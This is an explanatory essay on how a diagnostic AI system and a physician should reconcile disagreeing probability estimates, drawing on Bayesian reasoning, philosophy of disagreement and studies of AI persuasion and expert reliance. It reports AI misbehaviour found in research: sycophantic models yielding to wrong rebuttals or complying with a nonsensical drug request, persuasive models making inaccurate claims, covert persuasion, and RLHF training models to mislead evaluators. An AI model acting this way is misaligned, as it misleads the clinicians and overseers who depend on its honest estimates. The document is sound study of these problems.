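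The common prior is harder to defend. Aumann mentions the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But he admits that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. Aaronson asks anyone who appeals to different priors what caused them to differ. Whatever the cause, such as different teachers, the two people presumably shared a prior before it and have since differed only in their experiences. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to differences in their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they hold only because of their genes.

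This attitude is useful for a physician and a system because somebody can usually find out where their starting odds came from. If the system learned from patients who had already been sent for scans and the physician learned on a general ward, their priors are really two sets of evidence, and they can discuss which group of patients this one resembles.

More data won't always bring the physician's and the system's estimates closer. Suppose the physician believes that the ambulance's oxygen sensor gives random readings, while the system assigns every low reading a likelihood ratio of 4. A hundred more readings from that sensor could drive their estimates further apart. They need a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of the sensor's readings with blood samples.

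### Evidence that only the physician has

The physician now presses on the patient's chest and finds a spot where pressure reproduces the pain exactly, which suggests a strained muscle. The system has no record of this sign. Suppose the sign is a quarter as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one. This likelihood ratio of 1/4 reduces the system's odds of a clot from 4:1 to 1:1, so its estimate should drop from 80% to 50% if the sign is independent of the findings the system has already used.

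The physician's 20% already takes the sign into account. Without it, the physician's odds would have been even. If the two sides agree about everything else, the system must have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 that the physician lacks, such as the low oxygen reading. Once the physician learns of that evidence, the odds of 1 to 4 become even, so both sides arrive at 50%.

That result splits the difference only by coincidence. If the sign had a ratio of 1/8, the system's odds would fall to 1 to 2. The physician's odds without the sign would have been 2 to 1, so the system's extra evidence would have a ratio of only 2, and the physician would also arrive at 1 to 2, or 33%. A method that assumes the system is right, as model reconciliation does, would miss this correction.

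Some evidence is hard to put into words. Collina and colleagues give the example of a patient's reaction to touch, and their 2025 paper adds demeanour, mood and smell. A physician may only be able to say that a patient "doesn't look like a clot". The system can still treat that impression as a finding if physicians record it before the scan. Suppose that, among patients to whom the system gave about 80%, physicians had this impression of 10% of those who turned out to have clots and 40% of those who didn't. The impression then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the same as the tender spot. Counting only patients with similar system estimates helps to avoid double-counting, since the impression may come partly from a normal pulse that is already reflected in the system's estimate. The ratio also applies specifically to the physicians who supplied the records, and a newly qualified doctor's impression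 may be much less informative.

Sometimes an expert has no extra findings but thinks the system has combined the existing ones badly. *Modifiable Combining Functions* (Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy, 1987) describes such a case. A program calculates a 59% probability that a patient's history fits angina, based on moderate evidence of a typical episode of chest pain and strong evidence of risk factors. An expert says it should be 75%. The program's builders can insist that the expert is wrong, change the basic probabilities, or change the formula. Either change would alter the program's answers for many other patients.

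Their solution was a table that a formula fills in and experts can correct one entry at a time. This leaves the other answers unchanged, but the program ends up agreeing with the expert wherever the expert objects. Here the expert had a good argument, because the formula treated episodes and risk factors as independent. Without such an argument, or outcomes from similar patients, an objection isn't enough reason to change the table.

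### Giving way without evidence

An expert's disagreement is evidence, so a system may be right to revise its estimate when a physician objects. Based on the record of 200 patients, it should lower its estimate from 80% to 65% when it learns that the physician's estimate is 20%. If the physician then repeats the figure more firmly, or mentions thirty years of experience that the record already reflects, the system should stay close to 65%. The system should give insistence extra weight only if physicians who insist have been right more often than those who don't.

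Language models often give way much further. This tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence is called sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematics problems and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases, changing to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 15%. Counting both kinds of change as sycophancy exaggerates the problem, because a model should abandon a mistake when somebody points it out. The changes to incorrect answers are the worrying ones, and rebuttals that included a citation were the most likely to cause them.

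Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), asked five models to write messages telling patients to avoid one drug and take another, though the two were the same drug under different names. Some models complied every time, although they had the knowledge to recognize that the request made no sense.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. Sycophancy is evidently avoidable, since clinicians' incomplete lists hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro in the test by Lopez and colleagues.

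Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe this pull with a simple formula:

stated estimate = 50% + *c* × (honest estimate − 50%) + λ × (other side's estimate − 50%)

Here *c* is 1 for a system that is neither overconfident nor underconfident, and λ is the strength of the pull. The honest estimate already properly accounts for what the other side said. Suppose it is 65%, the physician's figure is 20%, *c* is 1 and λ is 0.5. The system then states 50% + 15% − 15% = 50%. If *c* and λ are the same in every case, a program can calculate the honest 65% from the two stated figures.

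They tested this on mazes in which two players each see only half the cells. Small models trained for the task got worse from round to round when the researchers distorted their messages this way. A correction learned from past outcomes, using both the current and the previous message, recovered nearly all the lost performance. With four general-purpose language models, exchanging stated probabilities was mostly no better than naming a move. Correcting those probabilities at least doubled the share of mazes solved after four rounds. For one of the models, though, a crude rule that excluded moves that were rarely correct did about as well as the correction. A hospital would be a harder test, because the pull might depend on the physician's seniority or tone.

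Hanson's result suggests another check. Across all the patients to whom a system first gave 80%, including those about whom the physician agreed, a rational system's final estimates should still average about 80%, because it can't expect a conversation to move it in a particular direction. If they average 60%, either the first estimates were too high or the system gives way too easily, and counting how many of these patients had clots would show which.

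Developers can also test the system by giving it the same case twice. In one conversation the physician reports the tender spot, and in the other the physician only says, "I'm sure you're wrong." The estimate should fall from 80% to about 50% in the first conversation. If it falls as far in the second, or stays at 80% in both, the system isn't responding to evidence.

### Peers and better judges

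Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler kind of disagreement, between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past. Christensen argues that each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view.

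Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend did the sum correctly and the other slipped, the evidence supports the first friend's answer, so that friend has better reason to keep it. But both friends think they are the one who got it right. Christensen replies that each must judge who is more likely to have slipped without relying on the disputed calculation, because otherwise anyone could dismiss a critic merely for disagreeing.

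Christensen's rule seems right for a physician who wants to reject the system's estimate because 80% "can't be right". The physician should look for independent grounds, such as the system's record or a mistyped entry. An absurd answer is different, because if one friend calculated a share larger than the whole bill, the other could be sure that something had gone wrong.

The physician and the system are seldom peers, since they have different evidence and different track records, so giving their estimates equal weight is usually a mistake. Suppose both start from a base rate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The physician hasn't examined the patient yet and stays at 20%, while the system has findings that multiply the odds by 16, which raises its estimate to 80%. Meeting halfway at 50% would multiply the odds by only 4, discarding part of the system's evidence even though the physician has no evidence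 against it.

When one side is a better judge than the other, the right way to defer depends on what makes them better. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes database experts, who deserve deference because they have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at working out what information means. A system that weighs findings very well but doesn't know about the tender spot is an analyst expert. The physician should therefore defer to the estimate the system would give if it knew about the spot, which is 50%, rather than to the 80% on the screen.

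Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on authority, holds that a better judge's opinion should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, because people who keep weighing their own reasons will sometimes overrule the better judge and will usually be wrong when they do. Jennifer Lackey replies that people who set their own reasons aside can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. She prefers to treat experts as advisers. Zagzebski's argument is strongest for findings that both sides have considered. It doesn't justify ignoring the tender spot, which the system has never considered.

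### Calling in a second physician

Physicians customarily settle doubts by asking a colleague. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" in which an AI system provides the routine second opinion. If it disagrees with the physician in charge, another human gives an opinion to resolve the conflict. Hospitals would save specialists' time whenever the physician and the system agree, and no physician would have to choose between overruling the system on their own and deferring to something that can't be held responsible.

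The rule needs a definition of disagreement when the opinions are probabilities. Calling the colleague makes most sense when the two estimates would lead to different actions. A difference of 60 percentage points may not matter if both estimates justify a scan, but a difference of five points may matter if the threshold for treatment lies between them.

How much the colleague's opinion should count depends on how independent it is. Based on the record of 200 patients, the chance of a clot when the two estimates conflict is 65%, or odds of 13 to 7. Suppose an independent colleague considers a clot unlikely in 30% of the patients who have one and 70% of those who don't. If the colleague considers a clot unlikely, the estimate falls to 44%; otherwise, it rises to 81%. A colleague who has just heard the first physician's reasoning may simply repeat it, and the likelihood ratio would then be close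 to 1. The colleague should therefore see the patient and the chart before learning what either side concluded.

The rule also doesn't check whether the physician and the system are both wrong when they agree. They are more likely to both be wrong if the physician saw the system's answer first, or if the system changed its answer to match the physician's. Kempt and Nagel's proposal therefore works best when the physician and the system record their estimates independently. A hospital could also send a random sample of the agreed cases to a colleague.

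## What moves people, and what moves experts

In most of the large experiments on AI persuasion, members of the public talked with a chatbot about politics or conspiracy theories, and the chatbot often changed their minds. Only some of these results are likely to carry over to a physician judging a patient.

### Evidence against firmly held beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and the model argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs meet social or emotional needs and would resist evidence.

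In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 people rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| People knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
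| People thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 |

Without facts or reasoning, the AI told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings, for example by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. This had about a third of the original effect, but because this version removed facts, sources and logical argument together, it doesn't show which of them mattered most. The other changes made no detectable difference, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so knowing the AI's aim might have weakened the effect by a quarter without being detected.

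In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the original kind of conversation, and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. If one person's probability fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, their odds would roughly halve, from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The physician's and the system's odds in the clot example are four doublings apart, so even this unusually strong effect would close only about a quarter of the gap.

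The AI also knew far more about the subject than most of these people did, an advantage it would not have with a specialist. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked may never have heard that a horizontal rod held out the flag. Information that is new to a physician is mostly about the particular patient, such as the oxygen reading in the ambulance.

Costello and colleagues found some evidence that people changed their views less if they thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak. The number of counterarguments they had heard made no detectable difference. A specialist who has already considered and rejected the system's argument would probably also be harder to persuade, and might be right.

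An AI can sometimes reduce belief without much specific evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced belief even in theories about events that had just happened, when there was no large body of evidence against them. People who had discussed theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were later less receptive to theories about the second, which suggests that the conversations made them more sceptical in general. General scepticism would help an overconfident physician, but it would also weaken confidence in a well-founded estimate of 20%.

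### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. Providing plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

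Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, even though some models had the person's written reasons for their opinion. This is weaker evidence against modelling what an expert believes than it seems. The other models could also respond to whatever people said during the conversation, so the comparison understates the value of knowing someone's reasons. Opinions about tax policy also seldom depend on a single missed fact, whereas an expert's estimate can depend on one line they haven't read in a chart.

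The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of its claims were accurate when it used the facts strategy, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs out of accurate ones.

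*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had out-persuaded them, 43 of the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still about four points less than AI did. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by over three times as much as professional canvassers did.

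Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

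The experts in this study did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were members of the public taking online surveys. The results therefore don't show that AI can out-argue specialists on their own subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But this lead is the difference between AI and human persuaders, so it doesn't show how much harder knowledge made people to persuade.

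The conspiracy experiments suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on sheer volume. An AI that wrote half as much made a third fewer claims, though still about 18 per conversation, and was at least as effective. The participants had given their reasons beforehand, and a few good answers to those reasons may have accounted for most of the effect. A disagreement with a physician is more like these conversations than like a political one. A physician who receives 37 claims about a patient will have time to check only a few, and has good reason to be suspicious of the rest.

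Plenty of plausible information can also persuade people of false conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the ones promoting a theory as more informative. An instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. Such an instruction is worth having in a hospital, though it can't correct errors in what the system has learned.

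### Open and hidden persuasion

In these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

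Secrecy may not explain the difference, because the covert chatbot could address the topic only when it came up, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The open conversation is the better comparison for a physician deciding whether to treat a patient, since the physician is already paying attention to the question. But few of the participants can have known economic policy as well as a physician knows clots.

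An AI that discloses its aim is less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some people, before the conversation, saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label had only a small effect. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew the AI's aim moved 9.1 points instead of 10.9. That result is compatible with this one, because the experiment was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably.

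A system arguing with an expert should disclose its aim anyway. If an argument becomes much weaker once the listener knows its purpose, part of its effect may not have come from the evidence. The warning may instead have made people discount good evidence, and these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

People also argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written them. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

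If physicians behave the same way, a physician who reads the system's arguments for 80% may move towards that estimate without mentioning the tender spot on the patient's chest, the one finding that should have changed it. Physicians might object more readily if they had seen the system's estimate change in response to earlier objections.

### One message or a conversation

A single message takes less time than a conversation and may achieve most of the same effect. In the second conspiracy experiment, some people received one message that answered their stated reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that this was 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

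For politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The messages therefore had about 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect. In both subjects, most of the persuasion happened without any exchange. A short note about the operation and the swollen calf might likewise have most of the effect on a physician that a conversation would. The better reason for a conversation is that it lets the physician correct the system.

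How long the effect lasts varies greatly. Belief in the conspiracy theories was still lower after two months. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading hardly matters for a decision the physician has to make this afternoon, but it does matter if the hospital hopes physicians will learn something they can use with later patients.

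### What radiologists do with a probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists estimate the probability of various findings in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' accuracy. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve accuracy on average. It helped when the AI was confident and made accuracy worse when the AI was uncertain.

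The radiologists departed from Bayes' rule in two ways. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image, so they counted the overlap twice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist's odds are 1 to 4 and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 16 when considered alone. The full 16 may apply if the AI detected something the radiologist missed. If it detected only the shadow the radiologist had already seen, its output adds nothing and the ratio is 1. The table shows what happens to a radiologist who ignores this overlap, and to one who ignores it and also gives the AI only half its proper weight. Halving the weight of evidence reduces a ratio of 16 to 4.

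| Overlap with what the radiologist saw | Correct ratio | Correct estimate | Ignores overlap | Ignores overlap, gives half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Half the weight | 4 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% |

In the middle row, the two mistakes cancel out. Training this radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the estimate in the first row and make the other two worse. It would be more useful to tell the radiologist what the AI's estimate adds to what they have already seen, which Guo and colleagues' information measure is meant to measure. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist use the AI's estimate.

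Other specialists have varied widely in how much they change their judgments when an AI disagrees. The veterinary radiologists seldom changed a provisional diagnosis, while the pathologists revised their estimates of the percentage of tumour cells a long way towards the AI's. These percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who knows this has good reason to revise more.

Physicians have also revised their decisions after reading a language model's advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about the case, read advice from GPT-4 and answered again. The patient was a white man for about half of them and a Black woman for the others. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians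 who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Everyone received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions. The physicians also chose answers rather than giving probabilities, and a person's probability can change a lot without changing their answer.

### Showing how uncertain the estimate is

A system can show a range or a curve around its estimate. In principle, this tells people how far to move. If two independent estimates of the same quantity have typical errors *s* (the person's) and *m* (the model's), the best combination gives the model a weight of

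*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *m*²)

Suppose someone guesses that an apartment rents for $2,000 a month, with a typical error of $250, and a model estimates $3,000. If the model's typical error is $80, the person should give its estimate 91% of the weight and move to about $2,907. If the model's typical error is also $250, the person should move only to $2,500.

For *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a curve showing its uncertainty, which could be narrow, wide, lopsided or double-peaked.

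People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model's prediction, as they should have. But people who saw the wide curve, or the double-peaked one that gave hardly any probability to the predicted figure, ended up at least as close to the prediction as people who saw no curve. The differences between the groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If they are real, showing uncertainty can make people trust a number more when it should make them more careful. Perhaps people took the curve as a sign of a competent model. The study can't show whether their estimates improved, because it treated the model's predictions as the true rents.

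The system's 80% describes uncertainty about whether this patient has a clot. A range around it, such as 60% to 92%, describes how well the system knows the frequency of clots in patients like this one. Suppose the physician's 20% comes from 50 comparable patients, ten of whom had clots. If the system's 80% comes from only ten other comparable patients, pooling the two groups gives 18 clots in 60 patients, or 30%. If it comes from 1,000, pooling gives 810 in 1,050, or 77%. This assumes that both groups resemble the patient equally well. The physician can use the number of patients directly, and it is harder to misread than a curve.

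In Biran and McKeown's stock experiment, by contrast, giving reasons slightly reduced agreement with the classifier but improved decisions. Agreement is therefore a bad measure for choosing between showing a range and showing reasons, since the display that produces more agreement may help less.

### Where experts differ from the public

In the rent study, people with local knowledge from having lived in or near Cambridge started closer to the model's prediction and changed their estimates less, but ended up about as close to it as everyone else. A specialist who hardly changes an estimate may likewise have started nearer the right answer. In the experiments with the public, researchers usually counted a larger change as a stronger effect, which would often be the wrong way to score specialists.

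*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviewed research on specialists who use AI and found that they often either rely on it too much or refuse to use it. Many find its explanations frustrating, too technical or irrelevant to their task, and stop reading them. Simkute also describes a growing gap between newer and more experienced experts, with the newer ones understanding AI better but knowing less about their field. The same display could therefore be too persuasive for a junior doctor and useless to a consultant.

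Trust in AI only modestly affects how far an AI persuades people, at least among the public. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that the AI lowered belief by about two points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But it still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. A sceptical physician might also respond to evidence they can check, even while thinking little of the system.

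Specialists should be better than the public at spotting false claims in their own field, and they have more to lose by accepting one. They also have more practice at explaining away evidence. The experiments on AI persuasion don't show which matters more, because the people who received the arguments weren't specialists. The nearest comparison is the eight-week project on AI risk, in which humans argued with each other, and long arguments about the distant future barely moved the median estimates.

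Most of the experiments with specialists tested something simpler than an argument about a probability. The radiologists saw numbers without reasons, and the physicians in the chest pain trial read advice but couldn't reply to it. Everett and colleagues let physicians discuss cases with an AI, but scored their diagnoses and plans instead of tracking a probability. None of these studies randomly assigned specialists who disagreed with a system's probability to receive the number alone, the number with its uncertainty, the reasons or a conversation. Until someone runs that comparison, a hospital choosing among the four has to rely on studies about conspiracy theories, politics and apartment rents.

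## Checking that the expert was convinced for good reason

A hospital that judges ways of presenting the system's case by how often physicians come to agree with the system could choose one that leads to fewer correct diagnoses.

### Why agreement is the wrong score

Suppose a physician and the system give opposite yes-or-no answers for 100 patients. The system is right for 70 patients and the physician for the other 30. The hospital tests two ways of presenting the system's case, a polished argument and a plain list of the evidence. The results below are invented.

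| | Polished argument | List of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physician accepts the system's answer when it is right | 60 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Physician accepts the system's answer when it is wrong | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Final agreement with the system | 84 | 56 |
| Correct final answers | 66 | 74 |

With the polished argument, physicians are right about 66 patients, accepting 60 correct answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. With the list, they are right about 74, accepting 50 correct answers and rejecting 24 wrong ones. Always following the system would give 70 correct answers, so consulting the physician is worthwhile only with the list.

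Like a test result, a physician's acceptance has a likelihood ratio. Physicians accept the polished argument 86% of the time when the system is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, a ratio of 1.07, so their acceptance is almost no evidence that the system is right. Their acceptance of the list is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 3.6.

The best method also depends on how accurate the system is. If the system were right in 90 of the 100 disagreements and physicians accepted its answers at the same rates, the polished argument would give 79 correct answers and the list 72, but always following the system would give 90. The polished argument does better than the list when the system is right in more than about 81% of disagreements.

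### Measuring appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well without relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers record a person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter:

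| | Person keeps their answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, AI is wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person was wrong, AI is right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

These labels depend on hindsight. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, describes someone who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than they are and accepts its answer, which turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call that over-reliance, although the decision was sensible. If nothing about the 100 patients showed which of the system's answers were wrong, the best policy would be to accept all of them, including the 30 mistakes.

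*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Hullman co-wrote, instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It distinguishes the loss caused by accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers from the loss caused by accepting the wrong ones.

Suppose the evidence is good enough for an ideal physician to get all 100 patients right. A physician who accepts 84 of the system's answers can at best accept all 70 right ones and 14 wrong ones, which gives 86 correct answers. One who accepts 56 could accept only right ones and keep their own answer for the rest, which also gives 86. Both methods lose 14 correct answers because physicians accept too many or too few of the system's answers. The polished argument loses another 20, and the list another 12, because physicians misjudge which answers to accept. Telling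 physicians to trust the system more, or to trust it less, can recover at most the 14.

### Scoring probabilities

When the answers are probabilities, the evaluator needs a proper scoring rule, one under which people can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. Squared error is proper. If a fraction *p* of a group of patients have clots and a physician gives each patient the probability *q*, the average squared error is

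*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the physician's estimate, so the error is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The plain distance between estimate and outcome is not a proper score, because it would reward exaggeration. A physician who believed the chance was 70% would expect an average distance of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%.

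Suppose now that 70 of 100 patients have clots, and that the physician initially gives each patient a 20% chance of having one, while the system gives each 80%.

| Physician's final estimates | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for everybody | 20% | 0.46 |
| 80% for everybody | 80% | 0.22 |
| 70% for everybody | 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 patients (54 have clots), 40% for the other 40 (16 have clots) | 70% | 0.15 |

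The last two rows have the same average estimate. A study that measured only how far physicians' estimates moved would rate them equally, but the physicians in the last row were the only ones who learned which patients were more likely to have clots.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments in which crowdworkers answered law school admission questions or judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, with an AI's help. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate than people working alone. Adding reasons for the answer did not significantly improve accuracy further. For the beer reviews and admission questions, reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Giving reasons for the two likeliest answers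 did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

An explanation that reveals a model's mistake is useful only if the reader recognises the mistake. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases of hospital patients. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when the clinicians saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

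Experience somewhat protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

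The recent studies are more relevant to a system that gives reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

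In 219 of the 736 decisions, only one of CORA and the physician was right at first. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where they were right. They ended up with 141 correct answers, but would have had 171 if they had always followed CORA. The results varied greatly with the physicians' opinions of the citations.

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
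|---|---|---|
| Accepted CORA's answer when it was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Likelihood ratio of being won over | 1.2 | 4.3 |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA, their acceptance was very weak evidence that CORA was right. But when they saw no supporting citation, they were too cautious. They rejected 33 of CORA's 50 right answers and were right in 40 of 75 cases. They would have been right in 50 if they had always followed CORA.

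The numbers of wrong answers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly vary the citations, so something else about the questions may explain part of the difference. They suggest that a source can be about the right disease and drug without containing evidence that establishes the answer. For instance, a guideline that lists low oxygen as a sign of a blood clot seems to support the system's 80% but doesn't show that low oxygen quadruples the odds.

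Agreement between sources can mislead people in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change how often people followed the AI. Trusting agreement is reasonable when the sources are independent, but assessments from the same system may share mistakes.

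A second AI may not help either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, but this rose to over 10% when AIs gave the same wrong answer. Letting physicians question the system may also give them false confidence. Gaole He (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, found that explanations and conversational interfaces may create an illusion of understanding, which can lead people to rely too much on an AI.

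### Training a system to be convincing

Developers can unintentionally train a model to make misleading arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer.

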